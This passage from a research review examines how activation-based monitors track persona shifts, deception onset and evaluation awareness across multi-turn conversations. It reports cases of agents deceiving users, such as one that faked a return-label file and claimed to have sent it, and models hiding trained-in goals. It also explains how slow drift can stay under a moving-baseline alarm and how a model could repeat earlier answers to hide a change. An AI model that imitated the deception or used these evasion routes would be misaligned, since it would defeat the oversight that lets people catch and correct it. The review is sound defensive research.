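The guesses were among the most accurate in the study. However, the instructed models showed their habits in 1.5–12.5% of answers where they shouldn't have, compared with an average of 0.14% for the trained models. These lapses may have made the habits easier to find. The instruction also states the habit openly, so the oracle may have recovered words from the instruction, which later tokens can carry, without detecting any change in how the model would behave.

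This experiment is a matched run, since the tokens being read are identical. Two turns of a conversation rarely are:

| Comparison | Weights | Earlier context | Tokens being read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned and original model | Different | Same | Same |
| With and without an instruction | Same | Different | Same |
| Words in an analogy | Same | Same | Different |
| Two turns of a conversation | Same | Different | Usually different |

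The difference in activations between two turns reflects both changes in the model's state and changes in wording. If a user moves from recipes to tax law, "legal vocabulary, formal tone" may accurately describe the difference but wouldn't help a monitor detect a new persona.

### A test between two turns

In none of these experiments did researchers describe the difference in activations between two turns with a known switch between them. A test of this could use the kind of conversations suggested earlier for testing Temporal Feature Analysis, some with inserted switches and some with harmless changes of subject, plus others with no change. The researchers would read activations at the same kind of token in every turn, such as the marker that opens the model's reply, and average them over a few turns on each side of the switch.

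A judge who hasn't seen the conversation would then choose what had changed from a list that includes "nothing". Several inputs would need testing on the same conversations:

| Input | What it would test |
|---|---|
| After minus before | Whether a description of the difference identifies the switch |
| Before and after, described separately | Whether subtraction is better than comparing two texts |
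| After only | Whether the monitor needs a reference at all |
| The latest message with and without the earlier turns | Whether removing the effect of wording helps |
| A difference from an unrelated conversation | How often the judge is right by chance |
| The transcript, without activations | Whether the activations add anything |

The last comparison may be the hardest to beat, since a persona switch is often obvious from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their evaluations. The more useful cases are where the state changes before the text does, or where the model conceals the change.

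The switches should also arise in different ways. In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, oracle descriptions led to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average for trained models, but only 10.8% when the habit was part of ordinary post-training. The models showed each habit about equally often under the different training methods, so weaker behaviour doesn't explain the gap. Testing only explicit instructions such as "you are now a pirate" could similarly overstate how well a monitor would describe a persona that emerges over twenty turns.

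With an autoencoder, researchers could also check a description against the activations. The reconstructor can turn the "before" and "after" descriptions back into vectors. If the descriptions are accurate, the difference between these vectors should point in roughly the same direction as the measured difference in activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that such differences can affect behaviour. They took a description of a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit", replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and turned both versions into vectors. Adding the difference to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

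### Confidence and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer with little basis. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways to tell good answers from bad ones. It tests four oracles on secret words, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

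| Source of confidence | Correct answers | ROC AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| A number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of 20 listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number is useless as a measure of confidence, since one oracle wrote "100" for essentially every answer. Listing the candidates worked best, partly because in free answers probability often went to generic words such as "secret" instead of the candidates.

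A monitor could similarly give the oracle a list of possible changes, but that gives up the main advantage of using words, which is finding a change that nobody listed. The list also needs a "no change" option, because this method always picks one of the candidates. For an open-ended search, agreement among repeated answers is the better guide, although the answers may consistently describe something unimportant, such as a harmless change of subject.

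The result also depends on which layer the activations come from. With one of the oracles, Torrielli and colleagues got 41% of answers right using a layer three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% using the middle layer. A developer who tried only the middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model's state contained nothing to report.

Training an oracle on the model it will monitor can make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a word and trained oracles on their activations. In the clearest case, a standard oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy hiding the same word only 35%. Probes could still detect the word in the oracle's activations, so the information had reached the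 oracle but was missing from its answer.

This may be because the hidden word was present throughout training, so mentioning it never helped the oracle tell one example from another. An oracle trained on a deployed model might develop the same blind spot for a trait the model always has, and then fail to report when that trait disappears. Developers can test for this by removing a known trait partway through a conversation and checking whether the oracle mentions it.

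## Can tracking change catch the start of deception?

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asked it to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own "return label" text file under the original filename, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. That report was false, but the deception may have begun earlier, when the agent made the fake file or when it first planned to. Anyone building a monitor that tracks change has to choose which of these moments it should detect.

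### Three possible onsets

Deception can begin when a model takes on a deceptive role, when it forms a plan to mislead, or when it writes its first false statement. These events can be many turns apart. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to act as a publicist and hide the reason for a product recall. The model has the role from the start, but it may not form a plan until a customer asks about the recall, and it doesn't lie until it answers.

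Researchers usually have labels only for the false statement, because they can check it against a record. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare each report with the tool results the agent had already seen. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents a hidden side task and marked the first step in which the agent pursued it. The instruction was in the prompt from the beginning, so this label marks when the agent first acted on the task, not when it planned to.

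A plan leaves no such record unless the model writes it in its reasoning. *The Point of No Return* (2026) estimates when a model becomes committed to deceiving. It samples continuations from successive points in the text, as Bigelow and colleagues did for ordinary answers, and counts how many end in deception. The rate can rise gradually or abruptly. Labelling 1.46 million sentences this way took about 5.3 billion sampled sentences, so the method can supply labels for research but takes too much computation to monitor conversations live. It also measures only how likely deception is, and that likelihood may be high before the model represents any plan to deceive.

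Activations can reveal a lie slightly before the model writes it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that when a prompt told a model to lie, its middle and late layers favoured candidate lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", at the formatting tokens before the reply. But the plan could have formed at the instruction, several tokens earlier.

### How probes score a reply

Researchers usually train deception probes on pairs of short, contrasting examples. In a typical pair from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model is told to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other, and it continues the same factual sentence in both.

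*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the Apollo probe, a widely used design. The probe is trained on the last five tokens of unfinished statements. Its score for a reply is the average over all tokens except the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceeded it. They also found a discrepancy in the original threshold code, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

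Averaging a probe's token scores over a whole reply hides when a lie starts. If honest tokens score 0 and lying tokens score 3, a 200-token reply that ends with a 20-token lie averages only 0.3. Zhang and colleagues use the highest token score instead, which catches short lies but also reacts to a single odd token. Both methods already compute a score for every token, so a developer could run a change detector on those scores without training a new probe.

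Other probes add a question to the conversation. Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe appends "did you lie?" and reads the activation at the model's answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", fill in "Yes" and then "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. Like subtracting an early baseline, this removes bias from the context. But both scores come from the same point in the conversation, so the method doesn't need an honest starting point and can detect a lie present from the start.

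### Lies that probes rank backwards

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on different kinds of lies by open-weight models. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's settings, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained the probes on activations from individual tokens and tested them on activations averaged over each reply. For each setting, the table gives the ROC AUC of a linear probe trained mainly on simple fabrications, then of a probe trained on that setting.

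| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same setting, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait such as being human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, a trained-in secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| A multiple-choice answer, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

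In the last row, the linear probe usually scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Kretschmar and colleagues had found the same reversal in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of 0.12. The last column shows that the activations do separate the two groups, but that probe reads a token after a follow-up question and may rely on cues specific to the setting. Subtracting an earlier reading can't correct a reversed direction, because the change will have the wrong sign too. Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in the harmful settings, but random errors would pull the AUC towards 0.5, so they wouldn't explain an AUC of 0.13.

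Lies that a model learned in training have also been harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, models built to have a known property for study. One assumes that the user is female and answers accordingly, but denies this when asked. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. The Did-You-Lie probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When the gender behavior came from a prompt instead of training, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from truthful replies.

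Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with 163,016 training transcripts and a probe that combines many tokens and six layers. They tested it on two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. In another test, probes separated a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997, so a general difference between the two models can't fully explain the results. These probes measure levels rather than changes, and they work on a lie that doesn't start during the conversation.

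### When the signal appears

There is little direct evidence on timing. In the closest study, *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or pretend to have succeeded. For each attempt, they marked the first step that revealed which it would do, and used only activations from before that step.

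The detectors compare an attempt's average activation with those of past honest and deceptive attempts. The AUC was 0.512 after one step, close to guessing, and 0.80 after ten. Averaging more steps reduces noise, but if every step carried the same weak signal with independent noise, ten steps would raise the AUC only to about 0.54. The signal itself therefore probably grows. However, the detectors were trained on averages over longer stretches, so one trained on first steps might do better than 0.512. The ten-step figure also excludes attempts shorter than ten steps.

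Scores vary less when steps are counted back from the decisive step. A detector that used everything before that step scored 0.894, and one that left out the last seven steps scored 0.904. The signal may therefore appear well before the lie and then persist, although leaving out seven steps also favours longer attempts.

Li and colleagues scored averaged levels, so their results don't show whether tracking change would work better. The first step looks like a good baseline because it barely predicts the outcome. Subtracting it would remove little useful signal and might remove differences between tasks.

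They also steered the attempts that their detector flagged. Steering made 121 of 216 deceptive attempts honest, but it also made 13 of 48 honest attempts deceptive. The direction evidently affects behaviour, but it may not represent an intention to deceive. The labels are based only on what the agent did, and a general tendency to keep going when stuck could produce the same results.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe to detect steps in which an agent pursued a hidden side task. Its AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. In an example they plot, the probe's score crosses its threshold at the first such step. The AUC pools steps just after the side task begins with much later ones, so it doesn't measure how quickly the probe detects the change.

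A change in the model's uncertainty is a less promising signal. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared false answers with the same model's baseline answers to the same questions. Uncertainty changed under some instructions to lie, but it rose in some models and fell in others.

Zhang and colleagues varied the timing of a message that told the agent to act against the user's request. Gemini 3.8 Flash deceived the user on all 24 tasks when the message came at the start, and in 12 of 23 judged attempts when it came at turn 2. But they had chosen these tasks because the model had deceived the user with the early message, so some decline was likely even without the delay. When the message was scheduled for turn 15, the agent often finished before then, and only 9 of 24 attempts received it.

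The transcripts came from Gemini, the deceiving model, but the probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of deceptive attempts at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns. Since GLM processes only the transcript, the probe can detect signs of deception in the text but not a plan that Gemini never expressed.

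A stronger experiment would introduce a reason to deceive at a random turn, so that the turn number alone could not predict it, and include a copy of each conversation without that reason. Researchers would ask the model what it believes before and after that turn, in separate branches of the conversation. They could estimate when deception became likely by sampling continuations, and have an auditor mark the first false statement. They could then report separate detection delays for the change of role, the plan and the false statement.

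### Evaluation awareness

The nearest well-studied case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and it may not say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

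To make this belief easier to study, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of testing from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The researchers then used the symbol as the label for the belief. They built the detection methods on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol means, and read activations from before the symbol appeared.

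All three kinds of method worked best at the position just before the model starts reasoning. For each kind, the table shows the version with the highest median AUC at that position.

| Method | Median AUC | Range over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.661 | 0.512–0.850 |
| Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation favours | 0.717 | 0.516–0.821 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 | 0.517–0.716 |

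Even these figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best of many versions and positions. One dataset also had a shortcut. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

None of the methods followed the belief over time. Donnelly and colleagues define the first step at which awareness becomes active, but the symbol they use indicates only whether the model became aware, not when. They scored 11 fixed positions separately. On real user chats, the best probe's AUC fell from 0.794 just before the reasoning to 0.640 at its start, and was close to chance later in the reasoning. It is equally possible that the belief faded or that the model represents it differently while reasoning.

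The label is imperfect too. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a general-knowledge test but in only 0.4% of one set of agent scenarios, even when the system prompt said they were an evaluation. In those scenarios, a missing symbol may mean the trained habit didn't carry over.

The same prompt could still provide a known onset. On a set of harmful requests, saying that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate of the symbol from 5.0% to 94.3%. Researchers could add that sentence halfway through a conversation and measure how long each method took to detect the change.

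### Constant and triggered dispositions

A hidden goal that comes from training and is active from the first token is present throughout the conversation, so comparing different points in the conversation can't reveal it, however good the probe. The same is true of a persona set by the opening message. Detecting the hidden goal requires a comparison with another model or another prompt. The table separates this case from others that do produce a change.

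| Source of the deception | What changes in the conversation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A trained-in goal, active from the first token | Nothing | The same conversation with a model that lacks the goal |
| A trained-in secret that the model denies when asked | The state during the denial, but not the secret | A similar question about something that isn't secret |
| Trained-in behaviour that a cue sets off | The state after the cue | Earlier turns, or the same turn without the cue |
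| A deceptive role that a message introduces | The state after the message | Earlier turns, or the same role used harmlessly |

Cooney and colleagues use the comparison in the second row. They ask the model that hides the user's gender whether it knows the user's age or hair colour, questions it can answer honestly. The natural comparison for the first row is the original model, without the extra training, but a developer may not have such a model if the goal arose during ordinary training.

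A change in the model's internal state may have nothing to do with deception. Asking the model for a story about a con artist can change its role as much as asking it to run a con. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that their detectors may have learned to recognise such a switch of context. The detectors were language models finetuned to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Their AUC was 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

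The labels are also least reliable for role-play, because a model acting as a publicist may hold different beliefs while in character. About 25% of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when a second model reviewed them with more information. A team at Google DeepMind argues more generally that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much probes rely on the role. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that the role no longer gave the label away. One probe's AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and a Did-You-Lie probe's fell from 0.901 to 0.328.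 An alarm based on either could sound when a character appears, whether or not the character says anything false.

Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe still scored 0.976 in this test. Its training data included prompts that demanded wrong answers, which the model could obey only by saying something false. The test covered a single turn, and they leave personas that emerge over long conversations to future work. They also count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, even if the user asked for it. A perfect probe would therefore flag the con artist's lines in the story, and a developer would have to check the user's request to see that nobody had been deceived.

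## What does tracking change miss, and how should a working monitor be built?

Comparing a conversation with its own earlier turns can't reveal a goal or persona that was there from the start. It can also miss a later change if the baseline moves along with the model.

### How a moving baseline hides slow drift

A developer might let the baseline follow the conversation, so that a harmless change of subject stops raising alarms after a few turns. A common way to do this is an exponential average, which mixes each new reading into the old baseline:

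b(t) = (1 − α) · b(t−1) + α · x(t)

Here x(t) is the level at turn t, b(t) is the baseline after that turn, and α is the weight on the newest reading. If α is 1, the baseline is the previous turn's level, and a smaller α gives a steadier baseline. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026), which studies how quickly a statistical model should discount old data, treats such an average as equivalent to (2 − α)/α equally weighted readings. With α = 0.1 that is 19 readings, so noise in the baseline adds about 5% to the variance of the change score.

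Now suppose the level rises by d at every turn. The change score is g(t) = x(t) − b(t−1). Each turn adds d to it, but the baseline also closes a fraction α of the gap:

g(t+1) = (1 − α) · g(t) + d

The gap stops growing once αg equals d, so it settles at d/α. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the gap settles at 0.2, even though the level moves by 2.0 over 100 turns.

| Turns of drift | Minus fixed start | Minus average, α = 0.01 | Minus average, α = 0.1 | Minus previous turn |
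|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If the alarm threshold is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the alarm misses any drift slower than 0.09 per turn, however long it continues. A patient attacker could stay below that rate. Summing the scores with CUSUM doesn't help if the rule first subtracts more than 0.2 from each score.

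The score also fades when the drift stops. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in models' outputs levelled off in both artificial rewriting tasks and a more realistic multi-turn benchmark. If activations level off too, the moving baseline will catch up with them. With α = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.07 after ten turns, even though the model is still just as far from its starting state.

A delayed baseline only partly solves this. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) leaves the most recent readings out of its exponential average so that the baseline doesn't absorb a real fault. With a delay of 20 turns, the measured change from a sudden switch would stay at full size for 20 turns. Under steady drift, the measured change would level off at 0.6 instead of 0.2, which is still below the alarm threshold.

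### Keeping a fixed reference

The remedy is to store the average of the first few turns, never update it, and compute a second change score against it. In the example, this score reaches 0.9 after 45 turns. The moving baseline is still useful for timing a sudden switch, and alarms based on it stop after a harmless switch. To detect a persona installed by the first message, the monitor also needs a limit on the level itself, like the one in activation capping.

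Smoothing is much less of a problem when the monitor applies it to the new readings instead of the baseline. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a standard detector that does this and compares the smoothed value with a fixed normal rate. With its suggested weight of 0.2, the smoothed level in the example would trail the true level by only 0.08, so after 100 turns the monitor would measure 1.92 of the 2.0 movement.

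A developer can also keep several references of different ages. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), which is about data streams in general, notes that fast drift needs a short window of readings and slow drift a longer one. It cites a detector that keeps several reference windows.

### Making readings comparable

Averaging over tokens or turns reduces noise but delays the alarm. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the main monitor averaged 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A later version used the raw values and a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. On artificial data with a large shift at turn 31, it nearly always raised an alarm by turn 33.

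Averaging across conversations avoids this delay when many conversations change in the same way, for example because a system prompt's influence fades at a similar rate for every user. In the same paper's simulations, a monitor that tracked right and wrong answers could reliably detect a drop in accuracy within one conversation only if the drop was at least about 0.5. Pooling six conversations lowered this threshold to 0.2, and pooling 18 lowered it to 0.1. Probe scores may need less pooling, because a graded score can carry more information than a right or wrong answer. However, pooling can't show which conversation has gone wrong.

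**Position.** A reading at the end of a user's message can differ from one in the middle of a reply even if the model's state is the same. The last token before the reply is convenient to measure because every turn has one and it is available before the model writes anything. An average over the reply is better for traits that show up only there. Either can work if the reference reading comes from the same kind of position.

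**Length.** Many scores change as a conversation gets longer. A monitor can correct for this by subtracting the average score of harmless conversations at the same turn. Researchers can similarly balance examples by length when they test a detector. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues did this for detectors that predict whether a model is about to stop reasoning. Longer passages are more often near their end, so the researchers put equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each 500-token band of the validation and test sets, and also balanced them for each prompt.

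Lu and colleagues could predict much of the Assistant Axis level from the user's latest message, so a monitor could subtract that prediction. A low reading after a message about grief would then look normal. But the developer may need to know that a model leaves its usual persona whenever a user is distressed. The raw level matters more for deciding whether to intervene, because it shows whether the model is in a risky state, while the adjusted score shows whether the model is behaving unusually for the topic.

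### Renewing and storing the reference

When a user finishes a coding task and asks for a bedtime story, the task has legitimately changed. The old reference may trigger alarms for the rest of the conversation, so the monitor needs a new one. Renewing the reference on a schedule, however, recreates the moving baseline. If the level drifts by 0.02 per turn and the monitor renews the reference every 20 turns, the score never exceeds 0.4, however far the level drifts in total.

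Renewing the baseline after every alarm is also risky. One method in the motor study waits for a set number of readings after it detects drift, then uses their average as the new baseline. This suits drift that engineers expect to be harmless. In a conversation, the new baseline could include the effects of a successful attack, as with TaskTracker.

A safer rule is to renew the reference only after a request from a trusted source, such as the user or the developer, and only if the level is within its normal limits. The monitor should also keep the original reference. Singh's method similarly compares its current estimate with a slowly updated copy, because the disagreement would otherwise vanish each time the method refreshed its main reference.

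References take little storage if they are scores. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, which take about 7 kilobytes at two bytes each, so storing one for each of a million conversations would take about 7 gigabytes. Storing one layer's activations for every token takes far more space, about 72 megabytes for a single conversation of 10,000 tokens. It also creates a privacy risk, because a prompt can be recovered from such a record, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed.

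A developer can't apply a new probe to stored scores, so if the probe changes during a conversation, the old reference and the new reading are on different scales. If the monitor stored the activation, it can recompute the reference with the new probe. Otherwise, it has to run the opening turns through the model again.

### Showing the change to users

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a chat interface that displays both trait levels and changes in them. The interface reads Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token before each reply and scores six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. A circular chart shows the current scores, and a "drift panel" plots one trait across all the turns so far. The interface also highlights the trait that has changed most since the previous turn.

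The interface highlights the trait that moved most between the last two turns, so it highlights one even when nothing important has changed. It can also miss a slow drift, which may never be the largest movement in any single turn. Karny and colleagues list this reliance on the last two turns as a limitation. The drift panel does show slow changes, but only if the user selects the right trait.

They tested the interface on 246 people, who each had two ten-minute chats, one with a helpful assistant and one with a role-playing character. Nobody saw any scores in the first chat. In the second, 81 people saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart calculated from the system prompt, and 80 saw the full interface. After each chat, participants rated the six traits, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the model's average scores during the chat.

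People who saw either display came 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's scores than people who saw none, and the full interface beat the fixed chart by 0.32. The benefit was concentrated in chats with the role-playing character. With the final turn's scores as the target instead, the full interface was not significantly better than the fixed chart. Only participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the model.

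The study compared participants' ratings with the same scores that the full interface displayed. The result therefore shows that people can follow and remember the display, which is useful, but not that they understood the model's behaviour better. One participant ignored the display and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat this as the participant's mistake, but the replies did read as supportive, so the score may have been wrong.

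The scores closely followed the strength of each trait requested in a system prompt (R² of at least 0.90), but this doesn't establish that they match the model's replies in a long chat. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages written to make the model more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66. Messages written to make it more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, so a user watching the panel for flattery might see almost no change.

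### Following personas through an answer

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record of changing personas is more informative than a single reading. They built directions for eight reasoning roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and scored every token of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They call the resulting set of time series a polylogue.

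They divided each answer's paragraphs into 20 equal groups and averaged each role's score within each group. Together with some measures of variability and of the final state, these averages made 186 numbers per answer. A linear classifier used them to predict whether the answer was correct. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler baselines on two of the four models.

| Input to the classifier | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 14B) | Phi-4-reasoning |
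|---|---|---|
| Scores on eight random directions | 75% | 80% |
| Scores on eight persona directions | 75% | 81% |
| Activation at the last token | 78% | 82% |

The persona directions predicted about as well as random ones, so their meaning added little. One snapshot at the end did at least as well as the whole record, which fits, since a late activation carries information from everything before it. Each answer had only one label, so the comparison doesn't show how useful the record would be for finding when a change happened.

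The persona scores add a readable explanation. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a high final-token score for the "monitor" role, which tracks progress and confusion. That score measures a level at one point, not a change. For Qwen2.5-14B, variability in several roles' scores mattered more, which is closer to a measure of change.

These explanations warrant caution because the activation scores often didn't match the text. A language model labelled each paragraph with the role it expressed. In two of the four models, ranking the roles by their activation scores predicted these labels no better than always ranking the most common roles first. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to between two and four independent ones. Herrmann and colleagues rescaled the scores and removed the correlations between them to compare the directions fairly,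 and anyone building a monitor with several persona directions should consider doing the same.

A live monitor would need a different way of aligning the paragraphs. Dividing an answer into 20 equal parts requires knowing where it ends.

### Can the text show the same change?

If a persona change is visible in what a model writes, a developer may not need activations at all. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure persona drift from text. Before a conversation begins, they ask a model three fixed questions about its persona's values, way of coping with stress and motivation. They repeat the questions later in a separate call that includes the conversation so far, so the answers never enter the conversation itself. An embedding model E turns each answer A into a vector, and the drift at turn t is

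drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

If the original and repeated answers have a cosine similarity of 0.85, the drift is 0.15. This score measures change in the text since the start of the conversation, so it works with closed models. Keeping the questions fixed removes some of the variation in topic. An activation monitor could use the same questions to get readings from closely matched text.

Luo and Laban used the measure to test a new chat history format for conversations between two models, in which each model sees every message labelled as its own or its partner's. The format reduced average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. For two copies of GPT-4o-mini, it reduced drift by 0.024 to 0.042, and the share of conversations in which human raters saw one model slip into its partner's role fell from 82% to zero. So a small change in average drift can accompany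 a large change in behaviour.

The distance can also grow for harmless reasons. Someone who has just discussed losing a job will probably describe their motivation differently without losing their persona. A developer would need to know how much the answers change in conversations where the model keeps its persona. A model could also conceal a change by repeating its original answers.

Other text measures can improve as the model gets worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* had models keep track of budgets, stock and other records over 100 turns. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last 20, while the similarity between repeated replies to the same message rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that used this similarity score to detect erratic replies would have shown an improvement. The final answers in those replies did agree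 less often, with agreement falling from 0.79 to 0.64, but this decline was slow and came long after the model had lost most of its accuracy.

It is more important to know how much activations add when a developer already uses the text well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined five sources of information: the answer itself, its format, its wording, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. It then added activations, keeping the data splits and the other scores the same. One task was to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, where the error was inventing an identifier. The other used multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ROC AUC for Llama-3.1-8B.

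| Task | Activations alone | Text and output signals | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Activations worked better on their own in the first task, but adding them to the baseline helped much less there, mostly because that baseline left little room for improvement. Adding activations closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in the first task and 17% in the second.

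The gain also depends on how good the text baseline is. Activations added 0.060 to an earlier multiple-choice baseline that used only the text of the chosen option, but 0.039 once the baseline included Llama's full response. Studies that compare a probe with a weak text baseline will therefore tend to overstate the probe's value. Li and colleagues studied errors in single answers, so their results don't show how much activations would add when a model changes state before its text changes, or hides the change.

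The best text baseline is sometimes a simple classifier rather than a language model. Ivanova and colleagues compared probes, GPT-5.2 reading the model's reasoning, and a classifier that uses word frequencies. Averaged over seven tasks, the word-frequency classifier was among the best methods on unfamiliar data. When the task was to predict whether a model would soon stop reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" almost every time, while all the probes had an AUC above 0.90. A developer who tried only GPT-5.2 could have concluded that the text held no useful signal.

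### A fair comparison

A test of change tracking should run every detector on the same transcripts. Some would have a sudden switch at a random turn, some a slow drift, and some an altered persona from the first message. Others would contain only a harmless change of subject, or no change at all. Researchers would then compare these inputs:

| Input | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Level | How well a snapshot works |
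| Level minus the opening turns, or minus a moving average | How well each change score works alone |
| Level and references in one classifier | Whether change adds anything to the level |
| Turn number and text length | Whether a shortcut explains the result |
| Word frequencies, a language model's verdict, and repeated fixed questions | How well text works |
| All text scores, then the level, then the references | What each kind of activation reading adds |

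The detectors should get equal training data and tuning effort. The researchers would set each detector's threshold on separate harmless conversations, so that it raises a false alarm in, say, 5% of them, and then keep it fixed. Matching the false-alarm rates matters most for combined detectors. If the level and the change score each have a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm triggered by either can have a rate of up to 10%. The combined alarm would probably catch more changes than either score alone, but so would the level with a looser threshold.

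For each kind of change, the results should include the share detected and the delay, with misses counted. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for finding the turn where a dialogue goes off track, includes trivial rules that choose the first turn, the last turn or a random one. A detector that can't beat these rules has learned little about timing. The benchmark also scores false alarms on normal dialogues.

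All the detectors see the same conversations, so researchers can compare two detectors by counting the cases where only one succeeds. Suppose 200 conversations contain a change, and adding the references raises the number detected from 120 to 130. The detector with references might catch 25 changes that the other missed, and miss 15 that the other caught. If the two detectors were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise about 15% of the time, so a test of this size would be too small to settle whether tracking change helps.
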